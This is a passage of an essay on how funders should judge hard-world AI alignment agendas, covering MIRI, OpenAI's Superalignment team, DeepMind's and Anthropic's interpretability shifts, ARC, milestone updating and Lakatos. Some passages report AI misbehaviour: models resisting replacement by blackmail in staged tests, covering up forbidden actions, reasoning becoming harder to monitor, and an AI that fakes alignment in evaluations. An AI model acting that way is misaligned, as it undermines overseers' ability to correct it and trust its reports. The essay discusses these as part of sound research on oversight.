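Abram Demski, a member of the team, described how the decision affected him in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and by August he had been out of a job for over a month and had not found funding. MIRI was not short of money, since it expected in December to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI 2024). The Howard Hughes institute pays people for two years after it ends their appointments, a practice that would have suited this case because MIRI had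 no complaint about the people.

MIRI now works mostly on public campaigning and governance research. MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a technical governance team and a small amount of in-house alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, so it had changed its purpose without shrinking much. Gretta Duleba, who has since left MIRI, stressed in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that the organisation never stopped technical alignment research. She explained that MIRI doesn't want to halt AI forever, so people will eventually need a technical solution. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI's publications included a memo on China's statements about AI governance and a news service called AI StopWatch.

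### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on large amounts of computing power. The premise was that people can't supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so this was research for a world where alignment is hard, though parts of it could also help with existing models.

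The team lasted about ten months. According to MIRI's summary, OpenAI disbanded it after both leaders left. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The four-year deadline, which would have fallen in July 2027, played no part in the decision.

The episode was not much of a test of the research. The team's best-known result came in December 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much weaker GPT-2, to imitate people supervising a smarter system. A training method that allowed GPT-4 to make confident predictions contradicting those labels brought its performance close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result was mildly encouraging and gave no reason to stop the research.

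The central idea also outlasted the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still expects AI systems to take over much alignment research. In a 2026 study, AI agents did better than experienced researchers at training out known faults, which suggests that at least the easier part of the idea was sound.

A fixed deadline is fair to a team that chose to spend its time on something else, but not to a team whose sponsor withheld promised resources. If the Superalignment team had survived without the computing power it was promised and missed a milestone, the miss would have been weak evidence about the research. A funder who sets a deadline for work inside a company should therefore ask the company to report each quarter how much computing power the team received.

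### Two interpretability teams change direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed course during 2025. Its ambitious work had aimed to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people could understand, with no date for finishing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Neel Nanda and the rest of the team said they would now try to directly solve problems on the path to safe advanced AI, chosen to suit their skills. They were disappointed by the results of ambitious interpretability, both their own and other people's. Earlier that year, their sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a simple probe. They also thought that most existing interpretability techniques struggled with behaviours that had become important, such as those of agents that reason at length.

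The team adopted three rules for future work. Researchers should measure progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for their real goal. One such task is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, to see how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Researchers who start from curiosity instead of a task should limit their exploration time, then use a proxy task to check whether they have found anything. They should also try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

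The team made this decision itself and doesn't seem to have followed a rule set in advance, but it is the only group here that responded to disappointment by setting time limits for its next projects. Such limits only partly suit an agenda that pays off only if alignment is hard. Testing a technique on a proxy task with an existing model can show that it isn't useful yet, but can't easily show that a complete explanation would be useless against a model that hides its reasoning.

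Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. Since Anthropic's founding in 2021, the team's main aim had been to fully understand neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, but it now also studies how models think at more abstract levels than individual components.

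One reason was that the original goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, had proved hard to reach. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team doesn't think these monitors are reliable enough to be the main defence.

The other reasons were urgent needs. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who rely on reading what models write may therefore start to miss things. Models had also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".

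Signs like these should make a funder think alignment is more likely to be hard, which makes research meant for that case more valuable. At Anthropic they raised the value of immediate work even more, because the team had the skills to investigate the incidents and few other people did. Theorists who can't help with an investigation give up much less by staying with a long-term agenda.

### The case for staying ambitious

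In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than most researchers believe. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought real networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, as the toy model of superposition does. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence.

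Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network that seemed to spread a car detector across several dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no other published example.

Almost no neuron in the last layer of the same network, InceptionV1, made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same training data, with ordinary design improvements developed since, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones used broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for all cars where a larger one had neurons for particular kinds.

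For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that roughly 90% of them have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Better tools may explain part of the difference. The earlier tools interpreted a neuron from the text before a word, so they could miss, for example, that a neuron for the Titanic also predicted "boat" as the next word.

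If Cammarata is right, the two teams became discouraged about the goal partly because one popular method had disappointed them. When a team reports a stalled agenda, a funder should ask whether the goal has failed or only the method.

The essay doesn't settle this yet. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and did the closest checks on small samples. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in interpretability. Above all, a good description of each neuron doesn't explain how billions of connections produce a decision, and a model's worst behaviour could lie in the few per cent that nobody understands. Goodfire could make the case much stronger by using its neurons to find a fault that someone else has hidden in a model, while other teams look for the same fault with probes and prompting.

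### ARC expands

In 2026, by contrast, Christiano came back to lead ARC, planned to spend most of the next six months on its research agenda, and expected the organisation to grow rapidly. He thought ARC's agenda was very similar to ambitious interpretability, at least the kind strong enough to train a model against, and that people should analyse the two in the same way. He thought ARC's approach was significantly more likely to work.

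Christiano doesn't have longer timelines to justify continuing, and MIRI's leaders drew the opposite conclusion from similar worries. The two sides disagree about how much research fits into the time left. In MIRI's view, eleven years of work had come nowhere near the goal. Christiano sees AI systems taking over much of ARC's technical work, and he considers a 10% chance of success excellent compared with the alternatives.

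Neither ARC's expansion nor the end of the Superalignment team was a test of the research. ARC still hadn't succeeded with trained networks when it began to grow, and the immediate cause of the growth was a leader's return.

### Reasons for the decisions

| Case | Time before the decision | Deadline or test set in advance | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy renews MIRI's grants | 1 to 4 years after the condition | A stronger case within 2–3 years | First an enthusiastic review, then a committee's judgement |
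| MIRI drops its 2017 directions | Almost 4 years | None known | Slow progress and its leaders' loss of hope |
| MIRI parts with its agent foundations team | About 11 years | None known | Faster progress in AI |
| OpenAI disbands Superalignment | About 10 months | Four years | Departure of both leaders |
| Google DeepMind's team turns to pragmatic work | Several years | None known | Disappointing progress and more useful problems |
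| Anthropic's team turns to nearer-term work | About 5 years | None known | Urgent safety needs and the difficulty of full explanation |
| ARC expands | Not applicable | Failure may show in 6–12 months | Christiano's return |

Google DeepMind's decision was the most clearly prompted by evidence about the research, and outsiders can read the negative results. Such evidence may also have prompted MIRI's 2020 decision, but it is private. Anthropic's decision had mixed causes. The agent foundations team lost its place mainly because its sponsors expected powerful AI sooner, and the Superalignment team because of a conflict inside its company.

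None of these organisations stopped work because a deadline arrived or a team missed a milestone. The two published time limits made no difference, since Open Philanthropy renewed before its limit and OpenAI disbanded its team long before the limit it had set. Neither organisation had tied its limit to a result that outsiders could check, so these cases don't show that stopping rules fail.

These few cases can't show how often such agendas fail, because they were chosen from well-known organisations that wrote about themselves. Foundations seldom publish their reasons for letting a grant lapse, and groups that carry on for years without results seldom explain themselves either. The explanations we do have come from the people who made the decisions. It is easier for them to write that AI moved too fast than that an idea was bad, and AI progressed so rapidly over the decade that they could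 nearly always give that reason.

The cases also aren't independent. Christiano and Olah both advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016. The two interpretability teams used the same methods and read each other's results, so the teams' changes of direction are weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be. Nobody knows what any of the abandoned work would have produced, and the same is true of ARPA-E's cancelled projects.

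Funders could easily make future cases more informative. At the start of a grant, they could ask the team to estimate separately the chance that the agenda reaches its goal given 20 years and the date by which AI will make the work obsolete. If the team later gives up, anyone can see which estimate changed.

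## When the hard-world condition shields an agenda from criticism

A team can defend its agenda by saying that the work was only ever meant for a world where alignment is hard. That may be true, but the team can also say it in reply to criticisms that have nothing to do with how hard alignment is. It can excuse work that is useless today, blame a bad review on reviewers who don't see the problem, or treat its own failure as proof that alignment is hard. It can also justify keeping its results private by saying they might be dangerous. The people who say these things are often the ones estimating how likely it is that alignment is hard.

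### Work that doesn't help yet

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues for hard-world research. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for alignment, people probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in worlds where it doesn't work, so research should concentrate on those.

Wentworth gave several reasons why trial and error might fail. He thinks RLHF hides problems from AI developers. Similarly, if a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages, they may write programs that fail silently, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, build it, and never think to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

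This is a good argument about where the danger lies, but it concerns only the chance of a hard world, not whether any particular agenda would reduce the danger.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that the chance of a hard world isn't fixed, because what people do before advanced AI arrives can strongly affect which world they end up in. For example, a tool that reveals a hidden fault would let engineers fix it by trial and error. The essay also warns that mistakes creep into any long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against evidence, a particular danger for theory about systems that don't exist yet.

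Some criticisms depend on whether alignment is hard. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an early outside criticism of ARC, described its research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". It argued that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably go the same way. ARC can fairly reply that it is preparing for the case in which experiments stop being enough, but that reply doesn't answer the criticism that its estimates did worse than a better sampling method.

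| Criticism | Is "it only matters if alignment is hard" a good reply? |
|---|---|
| No model in use is safer because of the work | Yes |
| No company has adopted it | Yes |
| Alignment is probably easy | No, because the critic is disputing the condition itself |
| The proof has a gap | No |
| A simpler method did better on the same task | No, unless the task favours methods that would fail in a hard world |
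| The team missed its own milestone | No |
| The theory won't apply to the systems people build | No, because it would then be useless in a hard world too |
| Nobody outside can see the results | No |

People sometimes treat the hard-world condition as a finding. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds* reports that in 2025 Wentworth challenged a proposal for building AI that accepts correction, citing his 2022 essay to suggest why current methods couldn't produce such AI. That essay describes ways trial and error could fail, but rejecting the proposal requires showing that one of them applies to it.

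### Reviewers who don't see the problem

MIRI forecast in 2016 that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. That forecast alone would have protected MIRI from almost any verdict, but Soares also named reactions that would surprise him. He would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the paper on inductive coherence, and still thought the paper was irrelevant to the problem. He gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see that paper and the one on asymptotic convergence, taken together, as legitimate progress. He also thought someone like Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist, would probably be at least a little excited about both papers.

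One outside reviewer wrote that the paper on asymptotic convergence added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with almost the whole review. He thought the remaining dispute was largely about which problems to work on, and that this choice rests on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", which are very hard to pass on. He hoped those intuitions would be easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

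That is a fair offer, because critics then know what would settle the argument. But it only works if outsiders can see the record, and two years later MIRI stopped publishing most of its research.

Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI partly because few people were clearly qualified to assess it, so Open Philanthropy's own low opinion might be wrong. This is a sensible reason for one modest grant, which allows time to learn more. But if nobody becomes better qualified, the same reason will justify a grant every year.

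Critics also struggled to find out what they were supposed to be criticising. Issa Rice tried to sort out the public debate in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (HRAD, or "highly reliable agent designs", was MIRI's name for most of agent foundations), and found that it wasn't even clear what people disagreed about. Rice described three possible arguments for the research:

- Studying these problems makes developers less confused about reasoning, which helps them even if no exact theory ever results.
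- Researchers will find a theory of rationality exact enough for people to build a safe AI from the ground up.
- Researchers will find an exact theory that predicts how any agent behaves, including one that somebody else trained.

A critic who shows that no exact theory exists refutes the second and third arguments but not the first. All three also assume that safety work on ordinary machine learning is unpromising, so the hard-world condition is only one of several things a defender has to establish. One critic commented that some of their earlier objections had turned out not to matter to the people doing the work, and that when a position is not clearly stated, an opponent has to work out what it is before rebutting it. Another commenter replied that it is hard to describe what becoming less confused will look like while you are still confused. Even so, a team can say which argument it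 relies on and keep to it until the grant ends.

Wentworth went further in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that most alignment researchers reflexively turn away from the hard problems and then rationalise it. Anyone argued out of one rationalisation, he wrote, will promptly find another. On this theory, a researcher who defends their work only confirms the diagnosis, so nothing they write could count against it. Wentworth admitted that he was being unfair to these researchers and linked to separate arguments against particular agendas, which researchers could rebut if they were wrong. One later reviewer of the essay complained of "armchair psychologizing".

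### Whether failure shows that alignment is hard

A team that has worked hard and failed might conclude that alignment is harder than people thought, and that research for a hard world therefore deserves more money. The first conclusion is often correct, but it doesn't follow that the team's own agenda deserves more money.

Suppose a funder initially thinks there is a 5% chance that alignment is hard and the agenda is tractable, a 20% chance that alignment is hard and the agenda is intractable, and a 75% chance that alignment is easy. The agenda pays off only in the first case. The team then misses a milestone. The chance of a miss was 50% if alignment is hard and the agenda is tractable, 100% if alignment is hard and the agenda is intractable, and 80% if alignment is easy. The 80% follows if the agenda is tractable in 40% of easy worlds, and the team misses half the time when it is tractable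 and always when it is not.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of a miss | Belief × chance | Belief after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, agenda tractable | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 3.0% |
| Hard, agenda intractable | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 24.2% |
| Easy | 75% | 0.8 | 0.600 | 72.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.825 | 100% |

The team is right that the miss makes a hard world more likely, raising its probability from 25% to 27%. But the miss also lowers the chance that the agenda is tractable in a hard world from 20% to 11%. The chance that alignment is hard and the agenda is tractable therefore falls from 5% to 3%, so the agenda is worth about 39% less.

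The general rule is

value after a miss ÷ value before = chance of a miss if hard and tractable ÷ overall chance of a miss

which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.825, or 0.61. A miss lowers the agenda's value whenever it was less likely in the hard-and-tractable case than overall. The rule assumes that a miss doesn't change how likely developers are to use the result or how much risk it would remove.

Further misses widen the gap. After three in a row, the chance of a hard world would be about 30%, but the agenda would be worth only 18% of its original value. The chance of a hard world would never rise above 31%, however often the team failed, because an agenda can be intractable in an easy world too.

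A team can escape this only by claiming that it would probably have missed anyway. If the chance of a miss was 90% even when alignment is hard and the agenda is tractable, the 5% rises to 5.3%, and the miss counts slightly in the team's favour. The funder therefore needs the team's estimate before the attempt, because hardly any team would propose a milestone it expected to miss nine times out of ten even if everything went well.

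An agenda can become more valuable when existing methods fail, but hardly ever when it fails itself. Suppose developers' best methods fail a serious test, and that this had a 60% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The probability that alignment is hard and the agenda is tractable then rises from 5% to 13%. If a team discovers a convincing reason why existing methods can't work, that also counts as a result, and it is much better evidence that alignment is hard than the team's own lack of progress.

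A miss also makes other hard-world agendas more valuable. The rise from 25% to 27% in the probability that alignment is hard adds about 9% to the value of an agenda that relies on quite different ideas. MIRI's turn towards policy, announced in 2024, followed a similar logic.

In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that many people wrongly took MIRI's defeat to mean that every similar approach was doomed. The researcher thought the broad goals of agent foundations were essential to any serious approach, and that MIRI had faults, including poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research. If so, the funder should lower its estimate of the team more than its estimate of the idea.

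### Private results

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publishing them would have a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent research group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

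MIRI gave several reasons for keeping its research private. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. It thought outsiders would gain little from them. It also worried that its insights might help people build more powerful AI, and it compared two kinds of mathematics to explain why it couldn't tell in advance whether they would. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation and can't make the calculation faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. But probability theory was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, because they no longer held back ideas that might turn out to be dangerous.

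These are real reasons, and a funder who dismissed them could end up paying researchers to avoid their best ideas. But MIRI acknowledged that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and it expected to bear the full consequences itself. Such drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. Since then, among other changes, money had become less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $3.75 million the previous year, and the grant probably made it easier for MIRI to do without the evidence that donors normally want.

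MIRI wrote that, for the moment, people would have to recognise its progress mainly through abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations, but its secrecy policy kept most of those arguments private. MIRI also told prospective recruits that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. That was useful to applicants, but a sceptical donor could learn nothing from it.

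Donors had to rely on MIRI's descriptions of its research. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace" in what was overall "a great year". The 2018 announcement said that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would open a way to tackle every basic alignment issue on their list. Two years later Soares wrote that it had largely failed. MIRI may well have been sincere, but outsiders could not have noticed the change until its leaders announced it.

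Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's policy of keeping its results private would at least produce data on what happens when a research organisation does this. MIRI went on to show that an organisation can do so and still admit failure.

A team can withhold results from the public and still show them to some reviewers. In 2016 MIRI presented logical induction confidentially to Christiano and Dewey, who each wrote a review. The 2018 policy allowed findings to be shared with selected groups, and a funder could have asked for reviews like those from 2016 every year.

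### Who estimates the difficulty

The agenda's expected value is proportional to the probability that alignment is hard. A team that persuades a funder to raise that probability from 25% to 50% therefore doubles the agenda's estimated value without making any research progress. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that MIRI seemed to put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents. It counted this partly in MIRI's favour, because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong.

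These estimates can be too high even if everyone is honest. People who think alignment is hard are more likely to take up this research, and those who change their minds often leave. A survey of the researchers who remain will therefore overstate how many careful people think alignment is hard.

AI companies have the opposite interest, in believing that alignment is easy. Wentworth illustrates this in *The Field of AI Alignment* with an imaginary chief executive who consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build advanced AI. The other's views leave some room for racing, and the chief executive adopts a simplified version of them as company policy. An estimate that alignment is easy deserves the same suspicion when it comes from someone who wants to release a model.

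An estimate is more credible when it goes against the interests of the person making it. Christiano runs ARC and would benefit from a high figure, so his estimate of 20–30% is better evidence than a higher one from someone in his position would be. A modest estimate can still be wrong.

### The matching shield of research on current models

Defenders of hard-world research can reply that research on current models is also shielded from criticism. Its researchers can always point to something that improved, but nobody can yet test whether the improvement will last in much more capable systems.

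Christiano pointed out in *Returning to ARC* that an AI whose real aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Its scores would improve just as an honest model's would.

The rule for a missed milestone applies here too. Suppose a funder gives a new training method a 50% chance of working on superhuman systems. The funder also expects a 90% chance that the method improves today's benchmark if it would work on those systems, and an 80% chance if it wouldn't. When the benchmark improves, the funder's estimate should rise only to 53%. The improvement may still be useful for today's models, but it is weak evidence that the method will work on superhuman ones.

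The discussion under Christiano's post shows how hard it is to argue about this. His critic claimed that models from different companies had caused cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, alignment techniques may help less than their benchmark scores suggest. Christiano said he was counting ordinary adjustments to the training environment, training on documents about intended behaviour, and using another model to monitor traffic as existing techniques. He thought such changes were more likely to help than his critic did, but didn't think that was worth arguing about there. Both accepted that the methods might scale, and neither named a present-day result that would change their mind.

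Wentworth thinks funding makes the problem worse. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on an easier problem, produces some toy results and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will work on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

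A later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer has a point, because funding a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of money, however important the problem is. Even on Wentworth's account, Alice was right to stop. The mistake is that nobody asked Bob for evidence that his results would matter for more capable systems. Funders should therefore ask Bob for that evidence and still expect Alice to show progress. Wentworth also wants the field to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems, so he too expects good hard-world research to show progress.

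Before the next, more capable model exists, a funder can at least ask a team working on current models to predict how well its method will work on that model. This wouldn't test the method on a superhuman system, but a method that needed new fixes for every model would look much less likely to scale.

### Groundwork that pays off late

Some research looked useless for a long time and then became essential. MIRI compared its work to that of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams of electrical and magnetic effects before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the ideas in a few equations. Its other example was Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus roughly two thousand years before anyone formalized it.

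People remember these cases because they succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the private intuitions that never became a theory, so we can't tell from these examples how often such work succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such programmes eventually succeed, that every successful one looks useless for its first 20 years, and that 95% of the others do too. A programme that has looked useless for 20 years then has a 2.1% chance of succeeding, so the long wait is almost no evidence either way.

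MIRI's examples also support its case less well than they seem to. Faraday couldn't state his theory mathematically, but he discovered many effects that other people could reproduce. Archimedes correctly calculated areas and volumes. Both produced results that people could check long before the formal theory existed. A funder can expect checkable results from a young theory too, even if they have no practical use.

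The time available is different too. Physics could wait for Maxwell, whereas MIRI itself thought that haste was essential.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos considered a similar question about when it is reasonable to keep working on a theory that has run into trouble. According to a simple version of Karl Popper's philosophy, scientists should drop a theory as soon as the evidence contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) says Lakatos thought this standard made the history of science look far too irrational, because scientists so often keep theories that it would count as refuted.

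Lakatos judged whole research programmes. Scientists protect a programme's central ideas by changing the assumptions around them. A programme is progressive if each change leads to an unexpected prediction and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Lakatos's *Science as Successful Prediction* calls a theory acceptable only if it "leads to the discovery of novel facts".

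This suits hard-world research because it lets a team keep its central belief after a failure, as long as the team keeps finding new things. For MIRI, that belief was that people need a principled understanding of reasoning to align very capable AI. The mathematical side of the programme did well for a time. Its work on logical uncertainty led to logical induction, and Soares gave another example from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. MIRI's researchers used Löb's theorem, a result about self-reference in logic, to show that two different programs can cooperate in a single round without being exploitable.

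The programme did much worse on predictions about real AI systems. When it took up new directions in 2017, it published no forecast of anything engineers would observe, so nobody could tell whether the change was progress in Lakatos's sense. In 2025, models blackmailed people in staged tests to avoid being replaced, which fits MIRI's old warning that capable AI might resist correction. But that warning didn't depend on the theorems, so the result supports MIRI's general view of AI rather than agent foundations.

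The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does better on Lakatos's test, though only for part of its agenda. ARC reports that its matching sampling principle produced many concrete technical problems to work on, and that progress on them clarified the larger plan. When the first version of the principle proved too easy to satisfy, ARC made it stricter, which is the kind of repair Lakatos wanted. ARC then predicted that deduction would beat sampling on wide random networks, and it did.

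Other changes look more like a retreat. Hilton reported that ARC moved to simpler networks after its early defeat on small language models. After Phase 1 of ARC's contest, the organisers chose networks that better suited its approach. Both decisions had good reasons, but by Lakatos's standard ARC now has to succeed on a harder case. So far its programme is progressive for random networks but unproven for trained ones.

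It helps that outsiders can see when ARC fails. In an earlier contest, ARC offered a prize for solving two problems about matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a grid of numbers. It received some useful entries but no complete solution, and said so when it closed the contest.

Lakatos set no date by which a degenerating programme has to recover, so a funder who uses his test still needs a stopping rule.

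### What a funder can require beforehand

Before paying, a funder can ask the team for a claim that could turn out to be false during the grant. The team has to agree that a failure would count against its agenda even if alignment is hard. ARC, for example, could claim that it can match sampling on its public 432-parameter model. A team with a theory like MIRI's could claim that some part of the theory applies to an existing AI system. Dewey had said that such an application would be most likely to change his mind.

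The team should also write down its chance of missing, both if the agenda is tractable and if it isn't. These figures determine how much a miss will lower the agenda's value. In the earlier example, the team put its chance of missing at 50% in the hard-and-tractable case, and the miss lowered the agenda's value by 39%. If it had said 10%, with the other figures unchanged, the miss would have lowered the value by 88%. A team that claims more confidence in its proposal therefore loses more if it misses.

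If a computer can't check the claim, both sides can agree on a named outside judge. Soares's forecasts of how Christiano and Aaronson would react to MIRI's two papers came close to this. The team should choose someone it believes is able to see the problem, and the funder should pay for enough of that person's time. After that, neither side can replace the judge for giving a verdict it dislikes.

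The team should publish its results by default, including failures. If it thinks a result is dangerous, it can show the result to the judge in confidence and set a date to reconsider releasing it. Researchers would still be free to think privately, as long as they showed someone the results.

The estimate of how likely a hard world is should come from someone who gains nothing from a high or low figure. Hardly anyone in AI safety fits that description exactly, so the funder may have to combine estimates from people with opposite interests, such as a theorist and an engineer at an AI company. The funder should settle on one number before reading the proposals and use it for every hard-world agenda. It can revise the number when existing methods succeed or fail on more capable systems, but not when a grantee asks for a renewal.
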